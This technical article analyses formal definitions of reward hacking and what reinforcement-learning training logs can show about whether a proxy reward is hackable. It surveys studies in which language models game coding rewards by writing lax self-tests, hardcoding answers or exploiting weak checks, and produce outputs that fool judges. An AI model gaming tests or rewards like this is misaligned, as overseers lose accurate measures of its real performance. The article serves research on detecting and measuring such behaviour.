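# Estimating reward hackability from training runs: worst-case definitions and local alternatives

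## Proxy rewards, true rewards and what a training run records

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is called the reward. Designers can rarely write down everything they want as a formula, so they train on a proxy reward, which is a score they can compute. The true reward is the score that expresses what they want. Behaviour that earns a high proxy reward may turn out worse by the true reward, and researchers call this reward hacking. In one boat-racing game, the trained boat spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the course.

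*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of when a proxy reward can be hacked. The definition covers every pair of behaviours in a chosen set of possible behaviours. A training run produces a single, usually short, sequence of behaviours, so its log covers only a few members of a very large set. It is not obvious what one can conclude from them, or whether some narrower property would be easier to measure.

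### Policies, returns and visit counts

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. A policy's return is the expected total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. For example, at a discount factor of 0.5, a reward one step ahead counts half and a reward two steps ahead counts a quarter. The proxy return is the return under the proxy reward, and the true return is the return under the true reward.

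It helps to split the return into what the policy does and what each action is worth. The visit counts of a policy state how often it takes each action in each state, again with later steps discounted. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and a robot vacuums the hall at the first and third steps of every episode. Its visit count for vacuuming the hall is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and if that action earns a reward of 2, it adds 2.5 to the return. The sum of such products over all states and actions is the whole return:

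return of a policy = Σ (reward for action a in state s) × (visit count of a in s)

Changing the reward does not change a given policy's visit counts, so the policy's proxy return and true return are two weighted sums of the same counts. Most of the theory follows from this.

Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. Language models fit this setting if we treat the prompt as the state and the complete output as a single action, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, following common practice in that field. The policy is then the model's distribution over outputs. The visit count of an output is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the model answers with that output, and the return is the average score. A cap on length makes the number of possible outputs finite, though enormous.

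### The definition of hackability

Take a set of policies, and write P for the proxy return and T for the true return. The two rewards are hackable on that set if it contains policies A and B with

P(A) < P(B) and T(A) > T(B).

Two policies A and B form an inversion if the proxy return is higher for B and the true return is higher for A. If a set of policies contains no inversion, the rewards are unhackable on it. Ties are not inversions, so a proxy that gives every policy the same return is unhackable against any true reward, but it is also useless for training. The choice of set matters because two rewards can be unhackable on a small set and hackable on a larger one that includes it.

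Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a set of rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, written [1,1,1]. The proxy [1,1,0] omits the kitchen, and the proxy [1,0,0] rewards only the attic.

| Rooms cleaned | True return [1,1,1] | Proxy return [1,1,0] | Proxy return [1,0,0] |
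|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1,1,0] is unhackable. To raise it, the robot must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, and the most it can give up is the kitchen, which is worth no more than the room it gained. The true return can stay level but cannot fall. The proxy [1,0,0] is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2). This is the only inversion among the 28 pairs of policies, but one is enough to make the proxy hackable. A training run in which the robot learned to clean the attic, then the attic and bedroom, then all three rooms would not show the inversion, because the robot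 would never clean just the bedroom and kitchen.

Leaving out fine distinctions can go wrong in the same way. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of [1,1,1] is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, while the true returns are 2.5 and 3. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which omissions are safe, other than checking that no two sets of rooms form an inversion. With 20 rooms, there would be over a million policies and more than 500 billion pairs. The favourable result for [1,1,0] also holds only for robots that never randomise, because two rewards are unhackable on the set of all policies only if they order the policies identically or one of them is constant.

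Skalse and colleagues use a definition that a single bad pair of policies can trigger because they wanted to know when optimising a proxy *could* make things worse. By optimising, they mean any search that yields a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards higher proxy reward. The search need not reach even a locally best policy. They assume nothing about the path the search takes, so a guarantee has to cover every policy. They admit that this is conservative, but defend it by arguing that researchers poorly understand optimisation in deep reinforcement learning and that its results are often random and suboptimal. Better tuning can also change behaviour abruptly. They cite a simulated running robot that started cartwheeling after such tuning and outdid earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

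The definition is also symmetric: swapping the proxy and the true reward changes nothing, even though only the proxy drives training. Counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises would leave the definition unchanged, because A followed by B is already such a sequence. Because of this symmetry, the definition counts some inversions involving a policy with low proxy return and very high true return that no search on the proxy would find. In the paper's example, a system learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen.

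### What the log of a run holds

At each training step, the current policy produces a batch of rollouts, which are sampled episodes or, for a language model, sampled outputs. The proxy reward scores the rollouts, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. Each step therefore has its own policy, but few projects save them all. A saved policy is called a checkpoint. Besides checkpoints, a log can hold the rollouts, their proxy scores and, for some rollouts, a label that approximates the true reward.

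Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) describe an unusually full set of training records in *SimHack*. They trained two small Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems, in 325 runs totalling 75,399 steps and more than 19.3 million rollouts. For every step they recorded the text of the rollouts, the reward and a label for the behaviour. Their proxy reward is 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3 for code that passes either the full hidden test suite or a weaker check, which they left as a loophole. In one environment the weaker check is a test function that the model can write for itself. In the other it consists of the few examples printed in the problem. The hidden tests run automatically, so every rollout can get a label.

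Where labels are harder to get, researchers label only a sample. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained chat models for 600 steps against a learned reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people or a stronger model would prefer. Each step used 64 prompts and 8 samples per prompt, for a total of about 307,000 rollouts per run. Every ten steps, the current policy also answered 500 held-out prompts, and two stronger reward models scored the answers as a stand-in for true quality, so the curve of true return has 60 points. The curve would have 20 points in the coding runs of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), where the researchers saved and tested a checkpoint every 25 steps over 500 steps, normally with one answer to each of 163 held-out tasks. A pass rate from 163 answers has a standard error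 of up to about four percentage points, so a small dip between neighbouring checkpoints may be chance. They also ran these tests at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word fragment, so the tests measured a deterministic version of the policy that produced the training rollouts.

The training rollouts are more plentiful but harder to compare over time. By default, Deng and colleagues drew 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts at a step, then moved on to other prompts. In some runs they sorted the prompts by how easy they were for the starting model or how often it hacked on them. The average reward can therefore change from one step to the next because the prompts differ, even when the policy has hardly changed.

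A rollout's hacking label doesn't always match its true reward. In the environment where the model can write its own tests, Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if its test function is harmful, for instance because it accepts a placeholder that always returns 0. The rollout counts as a hack even if its code passes the full test suite, so the hacking rate can overstate the loss of true return. In the environment with printed examples, they count a rollout as a hack only if it passes all the examples and none of the remaining tests. A solution that passes all the examples but only some of the remaining tests gets the full proxy reward and fails the true criterion, yet is labeled "other", so the hacking rate can understate the loss.

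Papers also differ in the denominator they use for the hacking rate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts only solutions that pass the visible tests, because it treats a solution that fails them as having exploited nothing. Deng and colleagues divide by all rollouts. If 20 of 100 rollouts pass the visible tests and 10 of those cheat, the rate is 50% by the first method and 10% by the second. *Countdown-Code* also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself prove hacking, since an honest but wrong solution can do the same. Its monitor looks for values copied from the tests or for hardcoded answers. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports a manual inspection of 400 flagged submissions that confirmed all of them, which is good evidence against false alarms but doesn't show how many hacks the criterion missed.

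### Approximating the true reward

Nobody observes the true reward directly. For code, the usual substitute is a set of tests that the training reward does not use, but these tests can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the broken tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. SWE-Bench Pro is an evaluation set, so the figure may not carry over to LeetCode problems, but any test that rejects correct code will count good behaviour as a loss.

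For open-ended text, the natural standard is human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check a trained system against held-out human judgements, because a high reward-model score is not enough. Collecting these judgements at every checkpoint is too expensive for most projects. Many experiments therefore follow a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the humans and a smaller model, trained to imitate it, serves as the proxy. This makes the true reward exact by construction and easy to compute, but the results concern the gold model's scores, which may differ from human preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), one gold model agreed with held-out human preferences 75.2% of the time.

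Wang and colleagues did more checking than most. Their two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 pairs of answers, and three language models from other families, acting as judges, agreed with the gold verdict on 85% to 87%. These rates are respectable, but both gold models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and may make the same errors. Agreement is also easier to reach on ordinary answers than on the outputs that optimisation favours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a proxy reward model has to be reliable on those outputs, and the same applies to anything used as a stand-in for the true reward.

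The effect of label errors is simple to work out for yes-or-no labels. Let θ be the true share of good outputs. Suppose a judge accepts a share s of the good ones (its sensitivity) and rejects a share c of the bad ones (its specificity). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share that the judge will accept as

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c).

If the judge accepts 90% of good outputs (s = 0.9) and rejects 80% of bad ones (c = 0.8), a checkpoint with 60% good outputs scores 62%. A later checkpoint with 50% good outputs scores 55% if the judge's error rates stay the same. The score falls by seven points instead of ten, because differences are scaled by s + c − 1 = 0.7, but it still moves in the right direction. Now suppose training has taught the later policy to write bad answers that look good, so the judge rejects only half of them. The later checkpoint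 then scores 0.45 + 0.25 = 70%, a rise of eight points even though the share of good outputs fell by ten.

The standard remedy, set out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), is to have people label a calibration sample, estimate s and c from it and solve the equation for θ. If the sample comes only from the earlier checkpoint, this correction increases the error, and the corrected score rises from 60% to about 71%. Fiedler found the same kind of reversal in real data. On biology questions, one judge's value of s + c − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and a comparison that shared calibration between the models gave a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive. He compared two separate models, and checkpoints of a single run may resemble each other more. But a run trains its later checkpoints to get high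 scores from a scorer, and a judge that shares the scorer's weaknesses will tend to be fooled more as training goes on. Fiedler advises checking the error rates for each model before trusting a comparison. For runs like those of Wang and colleagues, that would mean new human labels at each of the 60 evaluation points, or at least at the ones on which a claim depends.

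## What the worst-case definition implies for different sets of policies

For most sets of policies, applying a theorem to the two rewards is enough to determine whether a proxy is hackable, without any such labels or training.

### The open-set theorem

A reward is trivial on a set of policies if it gives every policy in the set the same return. Two rewards are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies the same way, including ties. A pair of rewards is unhackable on the set if either reward is trivial or the two are equivalent. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that there are no other unhackable pairs when the set contains an open set, meaning that around at least one policy it includes every sufficiently small change of the action probabilities. The set of all policies meets this condition. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, whatever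 its transition probabilities.

Suppose a model can answer a single prompt with a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The proxy rewards for these outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Both rewards rank the outputs in the same order, but they rank some policies differently, because a policy is a distribution over outputs.

| Policy | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer | Proxy return | True return |
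|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always partial | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse or answer fully | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.9 | 1.35 |

The policy that always gives the partial answer has the higher proxy return, but the policy that mixes refusals with full answers has the higher true return. This inversion occurs because the proxy understates how much better a full answer is than a partial one. Other splits besides 55/45 also produce it. If a policy gives the full answer with probability q and otherwise refuses, its proxy return is 2q and its true return is 3q, so any q between a third and a half produces an inversion with the always-partial policy.

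Skalse and colleagues give a similar example with an agent that moves along a line. The true reward is a bell-shaped curve over positions, and the proxy is a step function that looks like a coarse copy of it. At one position, standing still earns more proxy reward than going left or right with equal probability, but less true reward.

With one prompt and three or more outputs, a proxy is equivalent to the true reward only if it equals the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. For example, a proxy that scores a refusal 0, a partial answer 1 and a full answer 2 is equivalent if the true rewards are 0, 1.5 and 3. It is not equivalent if they are 0, 1 and 2.01. In that case, a policy that answers fully 49.9% of the time and otherwise refuses has a proxy return of 0.998 and a true return of about 1.003, while a policy that always answers partially has a return of 1 on both,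 so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. With several prompts, the constant may differ between prompts, but the multiplier must be the same. A learned reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly would therefore still be hackable unless the gaps between its scores were also proportional to the true gaps, with the same ratio for every prompt.

For tasks with many steps, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates an exact condition that Skalse and Abate had proved a year earlier. Two rewards order all policies identically if and only if one can turn the first into the second by combining three operations:

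- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.
- **S′-redistribution** changes how the reward for an action depends on the state that follows, while keeping its average for each state and action the same.

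Any other difference between a non-trivial proxy and a non-trivial true reward makes the pair hackable on the set of all policies.

### The mixing argument

The simplest way to derive this result is to use policies that can remember earlier events in the episode, known in reinforcement learning theory as non-stationary policies. Such a policy can choose at random between two other policies at the start of an episode and follow its choice to the end. Its proxy return is the weighted average of their proxy returns, and its true return is the weighted average of their true returns.

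If two non-trivial rewards have no inversion on this larger set, then some policy is the best by both. Among the policies with the highest proxy return, it is one with the highest true return. Any policy with a higher true return would have a lower proxy return, and the two would form an inversion. By the same reasoning, some policy is the worst by both.

The policy M(λ) follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both of its returns rise steadily from their lowest to their highest values. For any policy A, M(λ) therefore matches A's proxy return at exactly one value of λ, called α, and A's true return at exactly one value, called β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than A under one reward and a lower return under the other, which is an inversion. If there are no inversions, then, α equals β for every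 policy. This shared value determines both of a policy's returns, and both rewards rank the policies by it.

In the example with three outputs, the best policy always answers fully and the worst always refuses. For the always-partial policy, α is 1/2 and β is 1/3. A mixture of the best and worst policies at λ = 5/12, halfway between α and β, has a proxy return of about 0.83 and a true return of 1.25, so it forms an inversion with the always-partial policy.

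The argument doesn't carry over directly to stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues explain why with a hallway in which an agent can go left or right. An agent that mixes the policies "always left" and "always right" picks one direction and keeps to it. If it instead averages their action probabilities, it picks a new direction at every step, and half the time it is back where it started after two steps. Mixing and averaging are the same when there is only one step, so the argument applies directly to the three outputs, but the theorem needs another proof for stationary policies in general.

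### The gradient proof

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) contains a proof that also shows where the inversions come from. The paper is mainly about agents that plan inside a world model, which is a learned simulator of their environment. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real environment. The original proof by Skalse and colleagues relies on the return being a weighted sum of rewards, which doesn't help when the environment's dynamics change instead of the reward. The 2026 proof uses the weaker fact that, in any finite environment with discounting, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. It therefore covers changes in either the reward or the dynamics, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

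The gradient of a return at a policy is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the return fastest. If the proxy and true gradients at a policy inside the open set lie along different lines, some direction of change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the proxy gradient is such a direction. In both cases, a small step forward and a small step backward along this direction lead to two policies that form an inversion.

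In the three-output example, let p be the probability of a partial answer and f the probability of a full answer, with refusals making up the rest. The proxy return is p + 2f and the true return is p + 3f, so their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, 3) at every policy. These gradients are not parallel, so a change in policy can raise one return while lowering the other. Raising p by five percentage points and lowering f by two changes the proxy return by 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 and the true return by 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. For example, a policy with 40% refusals, 30% partial answers and 30% full answers would move to 37%, 35% and 28%. Its proxy return would rise from 0.90 to 0.91, and its true return would fall from 1.20 to 1.19.

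In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way throughout the open set wherever neither is zero, and the proof shows that the rewards are equivalent on all policies. The returns are ratios of polynomials, so their behaviour on a small region determines their behaviour everywhere. The agreement between the gradients therefore extends to every policy that gives each action a positive probability. Among these policies, those with the same proxy return form a connected set, so a path connects any two of them without changing the proxy return. Because the true gradient points the same way as the proxy gradient, the true return doesn't change along the path either. Policies with equal proxy returns thus have equal true returns, and whenever one return rises, so does the other.

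Unless the proxy and true-reward gradients point the same way everywhere, some small step creates an inversion. But with only one prompt and two outputs, a policy can change only by shifting probability from one output to the other, so a proxy that prefers the right output is equivalent to the true reward. Adding a second prompt or a third output makes conflict possible.

### Shrinking the set of policies

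A good learning algorithm may never produce most of these policies. The always-partial policy, for example, gets only half of the highest possible proxy return. Skalse and colleagues therefore considered two restricted sets of policies. One contains all policies whose return is within some margin ε of the best. The other contains all policies that are nearly deterministic, meaning that in every state some action has a probability of at least δ, for a δ below 1. Both sets contain open sets, however small ε is and however close δ is to 1, so the theorem applies to both.

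The three-output example shows why restricting the set fails. Each of the two policies in the table can be diluted so that the model gives the full answer 90% of the time and follows the original policy 10% of the time. The diluted always-partial policy gives 10% partial and 90% full answers, for a proxy return of 1.9 and a true return of 2.8. The other gives 5.5% refusals and 94.5% full answers, for a proxy return of 1.89 and a true return of 2.835. The always-partial policy still has the higher proxy return and the lower true return, although both policies are now within 0.11 of the maximum proxy return and give one output at least 90% of the time. With 99% dilution, they would be within 0.011 of the maximum.

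The same construction works in tasks with many steps when applied to visit counts. Suppose C is a policy inside the open set, and A and B form an inversion anywhere among all policies. One can move C's visit counts a small fraction t of the way towards A's, and separately the same fraction towards B's. The difference between the two new points is t times the difference between the visit counts of A and B. Since a return is a weighted sum of visit counts, both differences in return are also multiplied by t and keep their signs. If t is small enough, both points lie inside the region around C. Each point also corresponds to an actual policy, whose probability of taking an action in a state is the visit count of that action there divided by the total count for the state.

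A small neighbourhood of any policy that gives every action a positive probability, such as the current policy during training, is therefore hackable exactly when the set of all policies is. Many language-model projects penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, but the theorem gives the same answer for the policies within any fixed distance of that model as for all policies. The inversions do get smaller, however. In the example, 90% dilution reduces the gap in true return from 0.35 to 0.035, and only a definition with a minimum inversion size would reflect that.

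### Policies that a language model can represent

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to language models that receive several rewards at once. A model answers one prompt with one of three kinds of response, the first of which earns nothing. The other two can be described using the paper's example rewards, correctness and brevity. In the setting it plots, the "short" response is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while the "careful" response aims at correctness, is correct 91% of the time and is short 10% of the time. If the proxy is the sum of the two rewards, the short response scores 1.1 and the careful one 1.01. If the true reward is 0.9 for correctness plus 0.1 for brevity, the short response is worth 0.19 and the careful one about 0.83. The open-set theorem applies because the model's probabilities can take any positive values that sum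 to 1, but here two deterministic policies, always giving the short response and always giving the careful one, already form an inversion.

Li and colleagues also use a narrower definition, under which multi-reward hacking occurs only if the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than some policy with lower proxy return. If the weights in the true reward are changed to 0.51 for correctness and 0.49 for brevity, the short response is worth 0.541 and the careful one 0.513. The proxy and the true reward then have the same best policy, so there is no hacking under the narrower definition. The pair is still hackable under the worst-case definition, because a model that gives the short response 93% of the time and earns nothing otherwise has a higher proxy return than the careful response (1.023 against 1.01) but a lower true return (0.503 against 0.513). The worst-case definition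 therefore classifies both sets of weights as hackable, although maximising the proxy causes a large loss with the first set and none with the second.

A real language model can't choose its output probabilities so freely, which weakens the theorem somewhat. A model with 4 billion adjustable weights can change in at most 4 billion independent ways. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, called tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token outputs, and a general policy can change the probability of each almost independently. The policies the model can represent therefore form a much lower-dimensional subset of all policies, and this subset contains no open set. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes one source of this restriction, the softmax bottleneck. The model computes its next-token probabilities from an internal vector with far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, which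 confines the logarithms of the probabilities to a low-dimensional space.

The restriction matters less than it seems to. *Lost in Backpropagation* proves that an internal vector with only two entries can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, and it cites later work that extends the result to more complex distributions. Part of the gradient proof also holds when the model's weights replace the action probabilities. If the proxy and true gradients are both nonzero and point in different directions at even one setting of the weights, a small change to the weights creates an inversion. The theorem no longer guarantees such a setting for every pair of non-equivalent rewards. But with billions of weights, the two gradients are very unlikely to point in exactly the same direction at every setting.

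### Finite sets

On a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 2). The set of all deterministic policies is finite. In the household robot example, it consists of eight cleaning policies, and rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable on that set.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict preference between two policies. Each preference must pass through a tie before it reverses. At the first tie, the changed reward has lost at least one distinction but reversed none, so it is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. For example, suppose three deterministic policies have true rewards of 0 for a refusal, 1 for a partial answer and 3 for the best output. Lowering the reward for the partial answer to 0 ties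 it with the refusal, but doesn't rank any worse output above a better one. Lowering it further would rank the partial answer below the refusal.

The argument needs a path on which the first tie doesn't make all policies tie at once, since the resulting proxy would be trivial. Skalse and colleagues thought that such a path always exists if at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by also requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Consider the policies "always refuse", "always answer fully" and an even mixture of the two. Under any reward, the mixture's return is exactly halfway between the other two returns, so a reward can only rank the three in one order, rank them in the reverse order, or make them all tie. Every non-trivial proxy is therefore either equivalent to the true reward or hackable. Any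 set of two policies has the same problem, because two points always lie on a line. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight, and the problem is easy to avoid in practice because the visit counts of three policies rarely fall on one line by accident.

A larger problem is that the theorem has little practical use. It guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but it can't be used to determine whether a designer's existing proxy is unhackable. The proof also constructs its proxy from the true reward, by altering it slightly and stopping before any preference reverses. Knowing when to stop requires the true return of every policy in the set, and a designer who had those returns would have little need for a proxy.

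The choice of proxies can also be narrow. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Those policies have 24 possible strict orderings, but only 12 correspond to any reward. A reward that gives three of the policies equal returns must give the fourth the same return. The cleaning robot's rewards are similarly constrained because the rooms' values add up. If a reward doesn't depend on whether the robot cleans the attic when the other two rooms are clean, it can't depend on the attic in any other case.

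Making a language model deterministic, for instance by always choosing the most likely token, does not escape the open-set theorem when there are many prompts, because choosing different outputs for different prompts has the same effect as randomising. Suppose a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer earn proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Both rewards rank the three outputs alike, so determinism is enough if there is only one prompt. But suppose there are five equally likely prompts. A model that gives a partial answer to every prompt averages 1 on both rewards, while a model that answers two prompts fully and refuses the other three averages 0.8 on the proxy reward and 1.2 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these models in opposite order. Training sets usually contain thousands of prompts.

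Skalse and colleagues have no general rule for infinite sets that contain no open set, but they show with a three-policy example that a proxy can be unhackable on some of these sets and hackable on others. In terms of the three outputs, a proxy that assigns 0 to refusals and partial answers and 3 to full answers is unhackable on the set of "always answer fully" and all mixtures of refusals and partial answers, because it gives all these mixtures a return of 0. If the set also includes mixtures of refusals and full answers, the proxy becomes hackable. It ranks a policy of 90% refusals and 10% full answers, whose proxy and true returns are both 0.3, above a policy of always giving the partial answer, which has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

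### An answer that needs no training data

Skalse and colleagues conclude from these results that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim about hackability, at least for policies that can vary freely, but not the claim about safe optimisation. The proxy 0, 1, 2 is hackable against 0, 1, 3, but fully maximising it produces a model that always gives the full answer, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The true return may fall along the way, for example if training moves the model from the 55/45 mixture to mostly partial answers. Whether it does depends on the starting point and the algorithm, and how often losses occur in practice is an empirical question. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* likewise calls its own yes-or-no definition restrictive, because small and rare inversions are unlikely to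 pose a meaningful safety concern.

The answer to the yes-or-no question is almost always known in advance. A reward for one prompt with 1,000 possible outputs consists of 1,000 numbers. Proxies equivalent to a given true reward differ from it only by a multiplier and a constant, so a designer who wants equivalence can freely choose only two of those numbers. If the proxy's errors vary continuously and independently across outputs, as one would expect of a learned score, the probability that the proxy is equivalent by chance is zero.

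Suppose the proxy and true rewards for a programming problem are both pass-or-fail tests, and each test accepts some programs and rejects others. If even one program passes the proxy test but fails the true one, the rewards are hackable on the set of all policies. Deng and colleagues deliberately left such a loophole in their coding environments, so they could have known before training that their rewards were hackable in this sense. A designer who uses the true test itself as the reward also knows in advance that the two rewards match exactly and no inversion exists. In both cases, there is nothing about worst-case hackability to estimate from a training run.

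## What one training run can and cannot show about all policies

The open-set theorem establishes whether an inversion exists, but not how much true return can be lost in one. In practice, people also trust a proxy because its return and the true return rose together during a training run. A finite run can prove that an inversion exists among all policies, but not that none exists. It can also give a lower bound on the loss of true return in the worst inversion, but not an upper bound.

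### Confirming and refuting

Suppose the checkpoint at step 300 has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the checkpoint at step 200. These two policies form an inversion in any set that includes them both, so the rewards are hackable on the set of all policies. The absence of inversions carries over only to subsets. If no two of a run's 60 checkpoints form an inversion, the same holds for any 20 of them, but an inversion could still involve a policy that the run never produced.

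A confirmation depends on the accuracy of the estimated returns. Sixty checkpoints form 1,770 pairs, so if the true return never changed during the run, testing every pair for a drop at the 5% level would flag about 88 of them by chance. The remedy is to draw and label new rollouts for the suspicious pair and test it again.

A run can also confirm hackability when none of its checkpoints form an inversion. For example, three checkpoints might have proxy returns of 1, 2 and 3 and true returns of 1, 2 and 2.2, so that both returns rise throughout. By the mixing argument, we can use the first checkpoint for 49% of episodes and the third for 51%, which gives a proxy return of 2.02 and a true return of about 1.61. The second checkpoint has a slightly lower proxy return and a much higher true return, so it forms an inversion with the mixture. The same argument works whenever the points on a plot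 of true return against proxy return don't lie on one straight line. The levelling-off in this example, which most people would read as diminishing returns, is therefore enough to make the rewards hackable on the set of all policies.

The size of the worst inversion is harder to determine. In the earlier example, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the worst inversion is a move from a nearly even mixture of refusals and full answers to always giving partial answers. It slightly raises the proxy return and lowers the true return by almost 0.5. Now suppose a fourth output exploits a flaw in the scorer and has a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −10. Moving from always answering fully to always giving this output raises the proxy return from 2 to 3 and lowers the true return by 13. If the run never samples the fourth output, its log is the same whether that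 output's true reward is −10 or +10. An upper limit on the loss therefore requires other information, such as knowing that the true reward is a pass-or-fail test and so can't fall by more than 1.

### Logs that contain only returns

Many logs contain only the average proxy reward and average true reward of each checkpoint. A return is a sum of rewards multiplied by visit counts, so each checkpoint gives one linear equation whose unknowns are the true rewards of each action in each state. If there are more unknowns than checkpoints, many true reward functions satisfy all the equations.

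The visit counts of two checkpoints lie on a line, those of three lie on a plane, and those of n span at most n − 1 dimensions. The log determines a policy's true return if and only if the policy's visit counts lie in that line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Every mixture of the checkpoints meets this condition.

No one could use logged returns from the two checkpoints below to distinguish between true rewards X and Y. The proxy rewards are again 0, 1 and 2. True reward X is identical to the proxy, while true reward Y gives 0.5 for a refusal, −1 for a partial answer and 2.5 for a full answer.

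| Policy | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer | Proxy return | True return under X | True return under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always refuse | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always partial | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In this log, the true return equals the proxy return at both checkpoints. If the true reward is X, no set of policies contains an inversion. If it is Y, going from "always refuse" to "always partial" raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1.5.

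Y is X plus half of the pattern (1, −4, 1). The pattern averages zero at both checkpoints (0.6 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0 at the first and 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0 at the second), so adding any multiple of it leaves both returns unchanged. If we added ten times the pattern, a refusal would be worth 10 and a partial answer −39, and the loss from the same inversion would be 49. Since the multiple can be as large as we like, the log puts no limit on the worst loss.

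A third checkpoint with a different share of partial answers would rule out Y and, because there are only three outputs, would determine the whole true reward. But an alternative like Y that fits every checkpoint exists whenever there are more state-action combinations than checkpoints. A run like that of Wang and colleagues has 60 evaluation points, while a single prompt has about 10^50 possible ten-token answers. Measuring each checkpoint's return more precisely doesn't help, because the construction already assumes exact returns.

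### Labelled rollouts and rare outputs

Labelling a single partial answer is enough to distinguish X from Y, because partial answers score 1 under X and −1 under Y. Both checkpoints give partial answers 20% of the time, so 20 labelled rollouts have about a 99% chance of including at least one.

If a policy gives every output some positive probability, then every output will eventually turn up, and accurate labels will reveal the entire true reward. Anyone with that information could calculate the worst inversion without further training. Language models meet this condition when outputs are sampled directly from the model's probabilities, but not at temperature zero or when the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. When the condition holds, the obstacle is the number of rollouts needed.

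If an output has probability p, then n independent rollouts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If an output has a probability of one in a million per rollout, a log of 100,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of not containing it. With the roughly 307,000 rollouts in one of Wang and colleagues' runs, that chance is still about 74%. A 95% chance of seeing the output at least once requires about 3 million rollouts.

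The same formula gives an upper limit on the probability of an output that never appeared. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. If an output is missing from 100,000 rollouts, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3 in 100,000. For the one-in-a-million output, this limit is 30 times the actual probability.

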